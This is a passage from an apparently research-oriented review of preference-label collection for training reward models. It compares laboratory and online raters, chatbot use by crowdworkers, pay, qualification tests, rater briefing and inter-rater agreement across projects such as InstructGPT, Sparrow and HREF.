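Jonell and colleagues detected no effect of the setting on which network people preferred (p = 0.77), using a statistical model that allowed for differences between raters and between clips. The three groups' 95% confidence intervals overlapped for ICCs both between raters and within raters. Raters spent about the same time on each pair, although times varied more on Mechanical Turk.

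In four of the six attention checks, a written message or a synthetic voice told the rater to report the video as broken. Of the 72 raters, 69 passed all four, and the three who missed one were all in the laboratory. The other two checks showed identical clips side by side, so the right answer was "equal". At least one of these was failed by 32 of the 72 raters, with no detectable difference between settings (p = 0.91). Someone who prefers one of two identical clips may not be paying attention, or may assume that there must be a difference. In either case, some of the choices on the real pairs were probably arbitrary too, even in the supervised laboratory.

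The one clear difference was that laboratory raters wrote more than either online group in an optional comment box at the end. Jonell and colleagues suggest that this might reflect greater effort and commitment. Laboratory raters might also have felt awkward leaving the box empty with a researcher in the room.

### How far the result supports moving online

Jonell and colleagues conclude that online workers can replace laboratory participants in similar audio-visual experiments. Their data count against a large difference in overall preference but don't rule out a moderate one. Each group made about 360 choices. If each network wins about half the time, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two groups is 7 percentage points when all choices are independent, and 11 points when choices by the same rater have a correlation of 0.1. An equivalence test with a 5-point margin would have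 failed even if two groups had shown identical preferences. The paper reports a statistical power of 0.95 but not the effect size this refers to, so the figure doesn't show whether the study could have reliably detected a moderate difference.

Overlapping confidence intervals are weak evidence of equal agreement. When two independent estimates are equally precise, their 95% intervals overlap until the estimates differ by about 3.9 standard errors, but a difference of 2.8 is already significant. The within-rater ICCs are also hard to interpret. Jonell and colleagues don't describe any rater judging the same real pair twice, so the ICCs can't measure how often people repeat a choice. They probably reflect how consistently each rater favoured one network across different clips.

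A bigger limitation is that the main test compared each group's overall preference between the two networks, not its choices on particular clips. The overall preferences would match even if laboratory raters preferred the first network on half the clips and the second on the rest, while online raters did the reverse. Broukhim and colleagues found a similar pattern with text and speech. Jonell and colleagues used the same trial sequences in every group, so their design suits a clip-by-clip comparison, but the results would be noisy with about 13 raters per clip in each group.

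The groups also differed in who took part and how they were rewarded. The researchers matched the Prolific raters to the laboratory raters on age, gender, education and employment, but could not do so on Mechanical Turk, where they recruited only people in the United States with at least 10,000 completed tasks. The similar answers from such different people are somewhat reassuring, although without random assignment, the effects of setting and population could have cancelled each other out. The form of reward differed because the university did not allow cash payments in the laboratory. The researchers told laboratory raters that they would lose their ticket if they failed too many checks, while online raters risked losing only their bonus.

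Pay may explain much of the good performance online. Online raters earned about $28 an hour for a task that took about 20 minutes. In the earlier study that Jonell and colleagues were replicating, Mechanical Turk workers earned $9 an hour, and 79% of participants either dropped out or failed most of the attention checks. However, the earlier checks were also harder. Workers were expected to notice and report degraded sound or picture, whereas the new checks gave raters exact instructions. It is therefore unclear from these two studies how much of the improvement came from pay.

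### Preference labels from online raters

Data from a single setting help to judge how large a difference between settings might be, though they can't show what another setting would have produced. Metcalf and colleagues asked online workers to compare clips of a simulated figure learning to stand, walk or run, and trained reward models on these preference labels. Fifty people judged each pair and could choose either clip, call them equal or answer "cannot tell". Each task had ten rounds of 200 pairs, with the figure practising between rounds.

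Fleiss' kappa across all tasks rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. The platform and the instructions stayed the same, but the clips changed. At first the figure in the clips moved more or less at random, and by the end one clip in a pair was often a recognisably better attempt. A gap that large between a laboratory and a platform could therefore come entirely from differences in the clips.

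*Uni-RLHF* (2024) reports much higher agreement on a simulated driving task. Crowdworkers' preference labels on 300 segments of behaviour had 98% agreement with experts' labels after several quality controls. The researchers checked workers against a small set of expert answers, discarded labels below an accuracy threshold, and revised the task description when they saw recurring problems. This shows that online raters can closely reproduce expert judgements on a task of this kind. However, the figure is partly a result of the filtering, because workers who disagreed with the experts were the most likely to have their labels discarded. The same filter could remove legitimate differences in taste if raters were choosing between two chatbot replies.

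Kaufmann and colleagues describe an early language-model project in which researchers and freelance workers from Scale AI, a data-labelling company, chose among four outputs. Researchers agreed with each other on about 60% of items but with the freelancers on only 38% in one task and 46% in another. If chance agreement is 25%, as it would be for random choices, these rates correspond to kappas of about 0.47, 0.17 and 0.28. The researchers measured their own agreement on only a small subset of the items. They also differed from the freelancers in expertise and in how well they knew the project's aims, so setting is only one possible cause of the gap.

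No experiment seems to have varied both the setting and the number of judgements per session, either. Broukhim and colleagues knew of no work on how time spent on the task affects preference labelling, even in a single setting. Jonell and colleagues' result therefore applies to sessions of about 20 minutes. In a longer session, online raters might become careless sooner than laboratory raters because nobody is watching, or they might do better because they can take breaks when they like.

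### Lessons from speech-quality tests

Telecommunications researchers have compared the two settings much more often. They ask people to rate short speech clips with faults such as gaps or background noise, then average the scores for each type of fault. Naderi and colleagues used a dataset with 48 types, in which listeners rated single clips from 1 to 5. Averages from 192 laboratory votes per type correlated at 0.98 with averages from about 217 online votes. *Subjective Evaluation of Noise Suppression Algorithms in Crowdsourcing* (2020) reports a similar result for twelve test conditions with about 86 online votes each. Correlations with laboratory scores were 0.925 for the speech itself and 0.974 for overall quality.

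Such high correlations are weak evidence that individual labels are reliable. Naderi and colleagues found that online raters disagreed with each other more than laboratory raters did, but averaging about 200 votes removes most of this noise. By the Spearman-Brown formula, if a single vote has a reliability of only 0.2, the average of 200 has a reliability of 0.98. A developer who collects one preference label per pair has no votes to average. The listening task also differs from preference labelling because listeners score one clip at a time, and clips with worse faults generally sound worse.

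Naderi and colleagues also tested comparisons, which are more like preference labels. Workers on Mechanical Turk heard an original clip and a processed version in random order and rated the second against the first on a seven-point scale from "much worse" to "much better". The researchers ran the test three times with different groups of workers, and the average scores for the 40 test conditions correlated at about 0.94 between runs. But the scores correlated at only 0.17 with those from a laboratory test of the same recordings from the early 1990s.

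Naderi and colleagues argue that the laboratory was at fault. Its listeners had hardly marked down clips with added background noise, which the online workers clearly disliked. After consulting people involved in the original test, they suggested that participants had listened with one ear in a room with noisy equipment and had expected the sound quality of a 1990s telephone call. They concluded that researchers should no longer treat the laboratory scores as the correct answers. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result and did not test it. A controlled room gives every rater the same conditions, and if those conditions hide a fault in the outputs, the raters will agree with each other and still be wrong for the developer's purposes.

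### What supervision can change

Equipment is the easiest part of a laboratory to reproduce online, though some data has to be discarded. *An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation* (Naderi and Cutler, 2020) describes a free toolkit that runs speech tests on Mechanical Turk and checks workers' headsets and surroundings. In the first comparison test, 726 of 1,044 submissions passed all the checks, and in the later ones about 63% did. Developers who want speech or video labels should expect similar losses. Equipment probably matters much less when raters are reading text, as long as the answers fit on the screen.

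There is little evidence that supervised people pay more attention. In Jonell and colleagues' experiment, everyone who missed an instruction to report a broken video had a researcher in the room. The paper also describes three earlier studies in which Mechanical Turk workers passed checks on reading instructions more often than university participants, though the university participants were unsupervised and used their own computers. Another study found no difference. Experienced online workers look out for attention checks, so a high pass rate may partly reflect familiarity with them. Harder perceptual and cognitive tests avoid this problem, and Jonell and colleagues cite research in which anonymous, unpaid volunteers did about as well on such tests online as people in a laboratory. But these tests measure ability, and a person who can do the task well may still rush through it for money.

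People may also work more carefully when they feel watched, which can happen online as well as in a laboratory. *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* (2026) describes an online study with a practice stage that checked attention and created a mild "being observed" effect. The paper cites a 2015 experiment in which this effect made crowdworkers' responses more reliable.

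But an observer may also influence which answer people choose. Suppose a rater sees a rude joke and two replies to it, one blunt and one prim. They might choose the prim reply with a researcher in the room because it seems more respectable, but the blunt one at home. If many raters did this, agreement would rise and the reward model would learn what people are willing to endorse in front of a researcher. A developer could test for this by randomly assigning laboratory raters to work with the researcher inside or outside the room. If observation only makes people more careful, observed raters should repeat their choices more often when shown the same item again, but the reply most raters prefer on each item should mostly stay the same. If people are conforming, the majority preference should shift, particularly on sensitive items.

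### Chatbot use by online raters

Jonell and colleagues collected their data before chatbots could do this kind of work for people. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, measured how common the practice had become in July and August 2025. They ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy on two platforms, with the same entry requirements and pay of $15 an hour. They flagged respondents who either copied survey text and pasted in outside text, pasted text for every open question, or admitted to using AI. They flagged 8% of the 50 respondents on Prolific and 83.7% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk. The samples are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide (about 3% to 19% and 71% to 91%), but they are far apart.

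People can copy and paste without using a chatbot, and some who admitted to using one may have clicked at random. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk respondents also had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together, or one person may have been running several accounts. Other estimates of chatbot use that Xu and Malkin collected, from different tasks and methods, range from about 21% to 46%. To prevent chatbot use, Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific respondents not to use AI and flagged none of them, although the fall from four people to none could be chance. When they disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of respondents still used a chatbot, and 29.4% gave useless responses such as "yes" to an open question.

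These were survey questions, and preference labels might be more or less vulnerable to chatbot use. Clicking on one of two answers takes little effort, so raters have less reason to seek help, but reading two long answers carefully takes a lot. Chatbot use would certainly be harder to detect, because a rater who asks a chatbot which answer is better has nothing to paste back into the form, and one who uses a screenshot doesn't need to copy anything either. Tab switching would still be a clue, but Xu and Malkin found it unreliable because people leave a page for many other reasons.

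Chatbot use could raise agreement because many raters would be passing on the verdicts of the same few models. In Xu and Malkin's survey, flagged responses to an open question were more similar to each other in meaning than the rest were, with an average similarity of 0.54 against 0.35 on a scale where 1 means identical. To see the effect on preference labels, let s be the share of raters who use the same chatbot, and assume that it always gives the same verdict on a given item. Let a be the agreement between two unaided raters, and m the rate at which the chatbot matches an unaided rater. Then

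agreement = (1 − s)²a + 2s(1 − s)m + s²

If unaided raters pick the answer that most people prefer 75.5% of the time, two of them will agree 63% of the time, the rate found for Anthropic's dialogue data. If the chatbot picks the popular answer on only 65% of items, perhaps because it is biased toward long and polished writing, it will match an unaided rater about 58% of the time.

| Raters using the chatbot | Agreement between raters | Labels that favour the popular answer |
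|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63% | 75.5% |
| 8% | 62% | 75% |
| 40% | 66% | 71% |
| 84% | 87% | 67% |

Chatbot use at the rate found on Prolific has little effect, but at the rate found on Mechanical Turk it produces very high agreement and worse labels. Hidden repeats would not reveal the problem, because the chatbot would give the same answer each time, and extra votes would mostly count that answer again. Comparing the online labels with those of supervised raters would work better. In the last row of the table, online raters agree with each other 87% of the time but with unaided laboratory raters only about 59% of the time, which is less often than laboratory raters agree with each other.

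People who use chatbots in online studies might not use them for every question. Xu and Malkin found that only 67.4% of respondents flagged for suspected chatbot use answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others, even though the leading chatbots could all answer it. They suspect that some people used a chatbot for the open questions and clicked carelessly through the rest. Preference labels are multiple-choice answers, so such people would add random noise and lower agreement. A developer therefore can't assume that chatbot use will raise or lower agreement, and high agreement on an online platform is no longer good evidence that the raters were careful.

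Researchers can prevent chatbot use much more easily in a laboratory, where they control the computer and can see the screen. In an earlier in-person pilot with 88 students, Xu and Malkin did not observe some behaviours that were frequent online, such as visiting other websites during the survey. The pilot does not measure how often students would cheat, because the researchers had told them whether to use a chatbot.

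### When to use each setting

A laboratory is worth the cost when raters must hear or see fine detail, when they are likely to need help understanding the task, or when the developer must be sure that people made the judgements themselves. It suits collecting a small set of reference labels for checking the labels in a larger project. It is a poor choice when the developer wants to know what a broad population prefers, because a few dozen people who live near a university will not represent that population.

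An online platform is the better choice when the outputs are easy to judge on ordinary equipment and the developer needs many raters or a wide range of them. The choice of platform also matters. In 2020, Jonell and colleagues found that Mechanical Turk workers gave answers similar to those of laboratory raters, but Xu and Malkin's results are a strong reason not to rely on that finding now. Prolific looked much better in 2025, although Xu and Malkin's data predate the general release of AI agents that can operate a web browser and fill in a form without copying or pasting.

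For a large project, it makes sense to have raters in both settings label a sample of the same items before moving most of the work online. A test of equivalence within 5 points needs about 1,350 comparisons per setting, with two labels each, so the laboratory half would take 2,700 labels, or 60 hours at 45 judgements an hour. At $28 an hour, this would cost about $1,700, and perhaps twice that after allowing for each rater giving many labels.

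## Recruiting, paying, screening and briefing the raters

Developers who collect preference labels online must decide whom to hire and how closely to work with them. At one extreme, raters do a few tasks for small payments and never hear from the researchers. At the other, contractors earn an hourly wage, complete paid training and discuss difficult cases with the researchers by chat and video call. OpenAI tried something close to each extreme in two early language model projects, and raters agreed with researchers much more often in the project where they worked closely together.

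### Two early projects at OpenAI

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes the project from the previous section in which Scale AI's freelancers chose among four outputs. In one task they picked the most positive continuation of a passage of fiction, and in another they chose among summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers supplied written instructions and about 100 example comparisons. Scale AI then taught the task to a few trusted workers, collected items on which several of them agreed, and hid these in the freelancers' queues as tests. It removed freelancers who did badly, but labels were used in training almost immediately, so some of a poor worker's labels could reach the reward model before anyone noticed.

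To check the labels, two of the authors judged a sample of the same items.

| Who is compared | Positive continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two authors | 62% | 61% |
| An author and a rater | 44% | 38% |
| Two raters | 38% | 46% |
| Random choices | 25% | 25% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The previous section gives 38% and 46% as agreement between researchers and freelancers, as the main text does, but the appendix lists them as agreement between pairs of raters. The appendix is probably right, because it is more detailed and includes margins of error.

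The two tasks seem to have gone wrong in different ways. Suppose that raters share the authors' standard but guess on some items. Guessing lowers agreement between an author and a rater once, and agreement between two raters twice, so

author–rater agreement − 25% = √[(author–author agreement − 25%) × (rater–rater agreement − 25%)]

For positive continuations, this predicts 47% agreement between authors and raters, close to the observed 44%. For summaries, it predicts about 52%, but observed agreement was 38%, with a margin of error of 5 points. Guessing alone would not explain this gap. The raters appear to have shared a standard for summaries that the authors did not hold.

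Ziegler and colleagues suspected that raters were mainly checking whether a summary copied the post, which can be done quickly. The researchers had told them to penalise inaccuracy but had said nothing about copying. The trained model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of posts, which the researchers took as a sign that the raters were not judging the summaries as intended.

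Raters also had no quick way to report a problem. During one training run, a coding error reversed the reward, so when raters followed their instructions and marked down sexually explicit text, the model learned to write only that kind of text. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They later suggested giving every rater a way to stop the process.

To fix these problems, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, hired raters through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, and paid them by the hour rather than by the comparison. During paid training, raters saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only raters who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. After training, the researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours, showed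 raters cases where they had disagreed with others, and dismissed the lowest performers.

On a subset of two-way choices, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (standard error 2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (standard error 4 points). The difference is too small to show that raters agreed with researchers more often than researchers agreed with each other. Across the whole training set, raters agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time and with each other 72% of the time.

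Both projects used Reddit posts. Measured by kappa, which allows for the different number of options, agreement between raters and researchers rose from about 0.17 in the first project to 0.54 in the second, while agreement among researchers stayed just under 0.5. Closer contact may have led raters to adopt the researchers' standard, but other changes could also have contributed. The second project replaced four options with two, excluded cases where someone had no preference, used summaries from a different model, and collected labels in large batches instead of continuously. Its raters also wrote down what they thought each summary meant before they saw the post.

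### Agreement rates from later projects

OpenAI recruited about 40 contractors for InstructGPT from Upwork and Scale AI. In the screening test, applicants ranked outputs, flagged sensitive text and wrote replies to delicate requests. The researchers favoured applicants who agreed with them on at least about 75% of the rankings and flags. The contractors who supplied the training labels agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group from the same companies, who had not taken the screening test, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

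This doesn't show that screening lowered agreement. The second group gave no training labels, so they probably judged different outputs. They may also have followed different instructions, because raters were told to prioritize helpfulness when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations.

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes Sparrow, a chatbot trained partly on people's choices between replies. The researchers recruited raters through a crowdsourcing platform, but only native English speakers in the United Kingdom who had a degree. Raters worked through 5 to 10 practice tasks with explained answers, and the researchers used data only from those who passed at least 75% of the comprehension checks. Even so, agreement on the best of three replies was 67% without ties, which the researchers called "fairly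 low".

For *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected preference labels to test automatic methods of judging chatbot answers. They gave a qualification test to 50 people on Prolific, kept 16 and paid them $16 an hour. Four raters judged each of 1,752 pairs of answers. A rater's choice matched the majority of the other three 67.0% of the time. This measure gives higher figures than agreement between two raters, because a majority makes fewer errors than one person. For example, raters who independently pick the better answer 75% of the time would match the majority of three others 67% of the time, but a single other rater only 63% of the time.

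*Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025) also recruited raters on Prolific for $16 an hour, but in larger numbers. The 428 raters were American graduates who regularly used chatbots and had completed over 1,000 tasks. Three of them compared each pair of computer-generated user interfaces, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.525.

The table compares agreement between raters in these projects. The kappas in all but the last row are rough estimates. They are based on the assumption that the options are equally popular or, for HREF, on the paper's figure for random choices.

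| Project | Raters | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 2019 | Freelancers managed by Scale AI | 46% | 25% | 0.28 |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Trained contractors in regular contact with researchers | 72% | 50% | 0.44 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Screened contractors | 72.6% | 50% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Unscreened contractors | 77.3% | 50% | 0.55 |
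| Sparrow, 2022 | British graduates from a crowdsourcing platform | 67% | 33% | 0.50 |
| HREF, 2024 | 16 tested Prolific workers | 67.0%, with a majority | 48% | 0.36 |
| Generated interfaces, 2025 | 428 experienced Prolific workers | Not given | Not given | 0.525 |

A developer can't use this table to choose a workforce, because agreement varies about as much within a single project as between most of these projects. Stiennon and colleagues found that agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient raters on the easiest. In HREF, the same 16 people matched the majority on 59.5% of pairs when the task was to answer an open question and on 74.3% when it involved reasoning over numerical data. The projects in the table did not give the same items to differently managed groups, so the best evidence about pay, screening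 and briefing comes from narrower studies, most of them on related tasks.

### Pay and other motives

Paid raters may want to finish quickly, while volunteers may be interested in the task. *Personalized Feedback Versus Money* (Ye, Reinecke and Robert, 2017) compared paid workers on Mechanical Turk with volunteers on LabintheWild, a website where people take part in experiments to learn how they compare with others. Participants saw 30 websites for half a second each and rated their appeal from 1 to 9, then rated the same 30 again in a new order. This task is related to preference labelling but not the same, and it measures how consistent each rater is rather than how much raters agree with each other.

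The volunteers' two ratings of a website differed by 0.85 points on average, compared with 0.95 for ordinary Mechanical Turk workers, who earned about $6 an hour. This gap is small on a nine-point scale, though the researchers found it statistically significant. They seem to have treated the 30 pairs of ratings from each person as independent, which makes differences look more certain than they are. The volunteers had also chosen a different platform for their own reasons, so the study can't separate the effect of payment from the kind of people each platform attracts.

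Two further comparisons suggest that payment itself was not the main problem. Mechanical Turk workers with the platform's "Master" qualification and a record of approved work earned the same as ordinary workers, but their ratings differed by only 0.86 points, about the same as the volunteers'. When Ye and colleagues offered ordinary workers personal feedback as well as money, the average difference was 1.01 points, not significantly higher than the 0.95 with money alone. For a developer who already pays raters, choosing experienced ones looks more promising than adding feedback as a reward.

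Feedback could also harm a labelling project. LabintheWild shows people how their taste compares with others' only at the end, when it can't affect their ratings. If raters saw others' choices during the project, they might start to predict the majority's choice instead of reporting their own judgement. Agreement would rise, but the labels would contain less information about what each person prefers.

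There is less evidence on how much to pay. The higher pay in the experiment by Jonell and colleagues came with easier attention checks, so the effect of pay alone is unclear. Whether raters are paid by the task or by the hour probably matters too. People paid by the task earn more per hour if they skim, which would have made a shortcut like checking for copied sentences attractive. An hourly wage removes that incentive but rewards people for working slowly, which may be why Stiennon and colleagues set a minimum speed.

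### Qualification tests

A platform's own records are the cheapest way to screen raters, but they are a weak filter. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, recruited 200 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States who had each completed over 1,000 tasks, with at least 99% approved. Of these, 62 failed an attention check that told them to ignore the question and select particular answers. Low pay may have contributed, at only about $2 an hour for this stage.

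The other workers took a harder test. After training, they judged three summaries on six qualities, such as grammar and faithfulness to the original, and the researchers compared the workers' answers with their own. Only 26 of the 200 made few enough mistakes to continue. The next stage was to rate 40 summaries, which took about an hour, and 12 people completed it. The process cost $514, or about $43 for each worker found.

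Zhang and colleagues then gave these 12 workers a related task, which 8 of them finished. They rated from 1 to 5 how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another, but did not have to say which summary was better. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.534, compared with 0.080 among 276 workers who met the platform requirements but had not taken the test.

The test may not explain all of this very large difference, because the selected workers also had more practice. They had already spent more than an hour rating summaries, and each completed all 30 sets in the final task. The others completed two sets on average, so they had little time to settle on what a 2 or a 4 meant. Neither the test nor practice requires expensive recruitment. Eight workers from CloudResearch, a service that supplies vetted participants, reached an alpha of 0.513 on the same task.

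HREF used a shorter test for preference labels. Candidates saw 10 pairs in which one answer was clearly better, and had to choose that answer in at least 9. Suppose a candidate judges some pairs carefully, always gets those right, and flips a coin on the rest.

| Pairs judged carefully | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 74% |
| 100% | 100% |

The test removes nearly everyone who guesses throughout, but it lets through most people who guess on one pair in five. It also can't show how candidates decide between two good answers, where most disagreement arises. This is appropriate if the developer wants raters with varied tastes, but passing the test does not guarantee high agreement later.

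People may also work less carefully once they have passed screening. In Zhang and colleagues' second stage, one worker submitted most of the ratings in less time than it would take to read the articles. Removing this worker's ratings raised alpha from 0.396 to 0.454. Hidden test items throughout a project can catch this if raters can't recognise them. Ziegler and colleagues note that their test items became distinguishable from the real ones as the model's outputs changed during training.

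Removing the raters who agree least with others can also discard useful labels. Stiennon and colleagues left out labels from workers with poorer agreement and found that this did not help the reward model. They had already trained their raters and dismissed the worst, so even these workers' labels were probably informative enough to keep. Leaving out such labels might help more when raters are chosen less carefully.

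Raters also decide for themselves whether to take part and which items to rate. More than half of those who passed Zhang and colleagues' first test either declined the second stage or left before the end, for reasons that may have had little to do with their judgement. In the Sparrow project, raters could skip harmful material, and two said they had skipped a dialogue about sexual content because it made them uncomfortable. Allowing this is a sensible way to protect raters, but if the people most upset by a topic tend to skip it, the remaining raters may agree more closely about how harmful it is than the original group would have.

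### What raters are told

Instructions can be ambiguous without anyone noticing. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion and deception between AI agents, Prolific workers read conversations and answered yes-or-no questions about what the agents had done. One question asked whether an agent had offered to change its proposal. The study's scorer counted offers made at any point, as the wording implied, but the workers consistently ignored offers made after the other agent had rejected the proposal. Because they had independently settled on the same interpretation, the workers could agree with each other while answering a different question from the one the researchers intended.

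The same study shows that a platform's name and workers' approval records are poor guides to agreement. Its 247 workers all had approval rates of at least 99%, yet kappa between pairs of workers was only 0.27 on the yes-or-no questions. *MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants in conversations with several speakers, also used Prolific workers and reports a kappa of 0.56 for 11 people who marked responses as pass or fail against narrow criteria. Neither task is preference labelling, and the two differ in too many ways to identify what caused the gap. One difference is that the workers in *MSI-Bench* saw written evidence from a language model that had already judged the same responses. Reading the same evidence before deciding makes two people more likely to agree, whether or not the evidence is right.

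Raters' beliefs about the system can also change their preferences. The main example in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better if the car drives perfectly and much worse if it doesn't. A rater who watches the car complete the first stretch of the cliff road must judge how well it would drive the rest. Two raters who want the same thing may therefore disagree because one trusts the car more.

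Dandekar and colleagues adapt the Bradley-Terry formula to allow for this. For two actions from the same starting point, the difference in scores becomes α(v_A − v_B), where v is how well the rater expects each action to turn out, given their beliefs about the system's abilities, and α is how sensitive the rater is to the difference. Suppose the safe road is worth 0, arriving by the cliff road is worth 1, falling off is worth −1, and α is 2. An optimist who thinks the car has a 90% chance of arriving values the cliff road at 0.8 and chooses it 83% of the time. A pessimist who puts the chance at 40% values it at −0.2 and chooses it 40% of the time. Two such optimists agree on 72% of these choices, but an optimist and a pessimist agree on only 43%.

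When Dandekar and colleagues primed participants to change their beliefs about a system's abilities, the participants' preferences shifted significantly. Briefing can therefore change which output raters prefer, not just how consistently they choose. The effect should matter most when raters see only part of what a system will do, such as the first steps of a plan, and less when they compare two finished answers to a factual question.

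Developers should give all raters the same accurate description of the system. A consistent but inaccurate description could also raise agreement. If a developer told every rater that the car was an expert driver, they would agree more often on the cliff road, but a system trained on their labels might learn to take risks it could not handle. In simulations by Dandekar and colleagues, systems usually performed best when raters' beliefs were closest to the theoretical ideal, which often meant not assuming that the system would act perfectly.

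### When training produces agreement without validity

Training raters to follow the same rules can raise their agreement, but the rules may not capture what the researchers wanted to measure. In a study of annotation guidelines by Lee and colleagues, researchers worked in pairs, scored 50 chatbot replies separately, discussed their differences for up to half an hour, and scored the same replies again in a new order. Two of the six pairs repeated this until their average kappa reached 0.7. The other four moved on to new replies after each discussion, and none reached 0.7.

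The rules that helped each pair agree often settled questions that had more than one reasonable answer. When scoring how humanlike a reply was, some pairs looked only at the reply, while others also considered the conversation. A reply that repeated the user's words could score well under the first rule and badly under the second. Both rules can produce consistent scores, so agreement within a pair could not show which was better.

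The agreement also fell when the first two pairs moved on to new replies. Crowdworkers had to reach a kappa above 0.7 with the researchers on a trial task before they could join the main one. But among workers using one pair's guidelines, kappa in the main task was only 0.37 for appropriateness, 0.19 for humanlikeness and 0.09 for information content. Reporting only the trial result would have given a very misleading picture of the labels.

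Some procedures raise reported agreement even if the raters don't improve. In *Interpersonal Memory Matters* (2025), six students who had passed a test evaluated chatbot dialogues in daily batches, and had to redo any batch on which agreement fell below 0.6. The final kappa was 0.70. Suppose the true kappa is 0.55, the measured value varies between batches with a standard deviation of 0.10, and raters redo each batch until it reaches 0.6. The accepted batches will have an average kappa of about 0.66 purely because the low ones were thrown away. The students may well have improved, but we can't tell from the final kappa by how much. Agreement on each batch's first set of ratings would be a fairer measure.

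Comparing trained raters with people outside the group is a better test of validity, and the results can be disappointing. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier project on summaries in which crowdworkers and experts each agreed reasonably well among themselves, but the two groups' ratings were uncorrelated. Zhang and colleagues compared their selected workers with experts on 50 questions and found a correlation of only 0.03. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.61 to 0.65, so the true correlation could be strong or even negative. GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.83 with those of the same experts, which suggests that the experts' answers were not arbitrary.

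Developers still have reason to train raters. Without a shared standard, raters interpret "better" in their own ways, and a reward model learns an average of their interpretations that nobody may have intended. Stiennon and colleagues avoided some of this difficulty by stating whose standard they wanted. They wanted summaries that were as good as possible by the researchers' own judgement, and they hired raters because they could not do all the comparisons themselves. For that goal, agreement with the researchers directly measures success. When the researchers discussed comparisons, their own agreement rose to about 95%, from between 65% and 80% without discussion. Much of their disagreement could therefore be resolved, although people who discuss a question may also give way to a confident colleague.

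Whether training improves the labels depends on what the developer wants them to represent. The Sparrow researchers wrote rules for their chatbot, such as not giving medical advice. If the labels record whether a reply broke a rule, it makes sense to train raters until they apply the rule the same way. But if the developer wants to know whether the public prefers warm or blunt replies, training raters to agree would replace the public's preferences with the developer's.

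Ziegler and colleagues suggest asking narrower questions where possible, such as what is wrong with a summary, because two people who disagree about its worst fault may still accept that both faults are real. Lee and colleagues recommend recording the discussions in which researchers settle their rules and publishing the guidelines, so that others can see which choices contributed to a high kappa. A developer can also ask a second team to write its own guidelines and train its own raters, then give both groups of raters and some untrained users the same sample of items. If each trained group agrees internally but the two groups choose different answers, the training has taught raters the rules of their own team. If the two groups agree with each other but not with the untrained users, the developer has to decide whose preferences the system should follow.

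## Choosing what raters see or hear and how they answer

Raters with the same training and instructions may still choose differently if a developer changes how outputs are presented or how raters record their answers. Researchers can test this fairly directly because they can easily show the same items in two formats. The evidence below comes from preference labels, except for the experiment on screen layout, which used classification, a related task.

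### Reading answers and hearing them

To compare text with speech, Broukhim and colleagues took 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two chatbot replies, and converted the replies to synthetic speech. They left out offensive or distressing material and made sure a quarter of the pairs differed greatly in length. They recruited 106 people in the United States through Prolific and paid them $12 an hour. Half read the replies and half listened to them, but everyone read the earlier part of the conversation.

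Both groups received the two replies one after the other, and listeners had to play each one to the end. Raters scored each reply from 1 to 100 on a slider that hid the number, then chose the better one or marked a tie, and could explain why. After exclusions, 94 raters remained, and each reply had 8 to 10 scores.

The averaged scores had ICCs of 0.81 for speech and 0.74 for text. By the Spearman-Brown formula, an ICC of 0.80 for nine raters corresponds to 0.31 for one, which is poor by Koo and Li's standard, and 0.57 for three, which is moderate. By the same formula, the speech and text figures imply that reaching 0.75, the lower limit of "good", would take seven listeners or ten readers.

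Listeners and readers were about equally reliable, but they seem to have judged the replies differently. Both groups scored longer replies higher, but the effect was about 40% larger for readers (p = 0.045). Listeners can't skim a reply or see how long it is, so length may affect their scores less. In their comments, listeners used the words "user" and "help" more often, while readers more often mentioned "detail". Broukhim and colleagues suggest that listeners thought more about whether a reply served the person asking, and readers more about its content.

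Readers and listeners disagreed most about two replies to a request for an interesting fact about fish. One reply gave three facts and the other gave one. Readers scored the three-fact reply at 82 and the single fact at 48, and one complained that the second reply "only gave one". Listeners scored them at 58 and 91, and one said that the longer reply had gone off course. In another pair, a film recommendation ended with invented dialogue. Readers scored it about the same as the alternative, but listeners scored it 41 points lower, probably because they had to listen to all of the dialogue.

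These are extreme cases, which the researchers found by ranking all 100 prompts by the size of the disagreement. But they show how readers' labels could mislead a developer building a voice assistant. A reward model trained on those labels would favour the three-fact reply, and the assistant would learn to give answers that its users find long-winded.

### How much of the mismatch is noise

Text and speech had the same winner on only 53 of the 100 prompts, but this is limited evidence of a conflict because winners were also unstable within each medium. On 30 of the prompts, Broukhim and colleagues repeatedly split each group of raters into random halves, with only four or five raters per reply in each half. The two halves had the same winner on an average of 54% of prompts for text and 56% for speech. If the gaps between scores are roughly normally distributed, two full groups using the same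 medium would agree on about 59% of these prompts. The 53% agreement between text and speech has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is compatible with that estimate.

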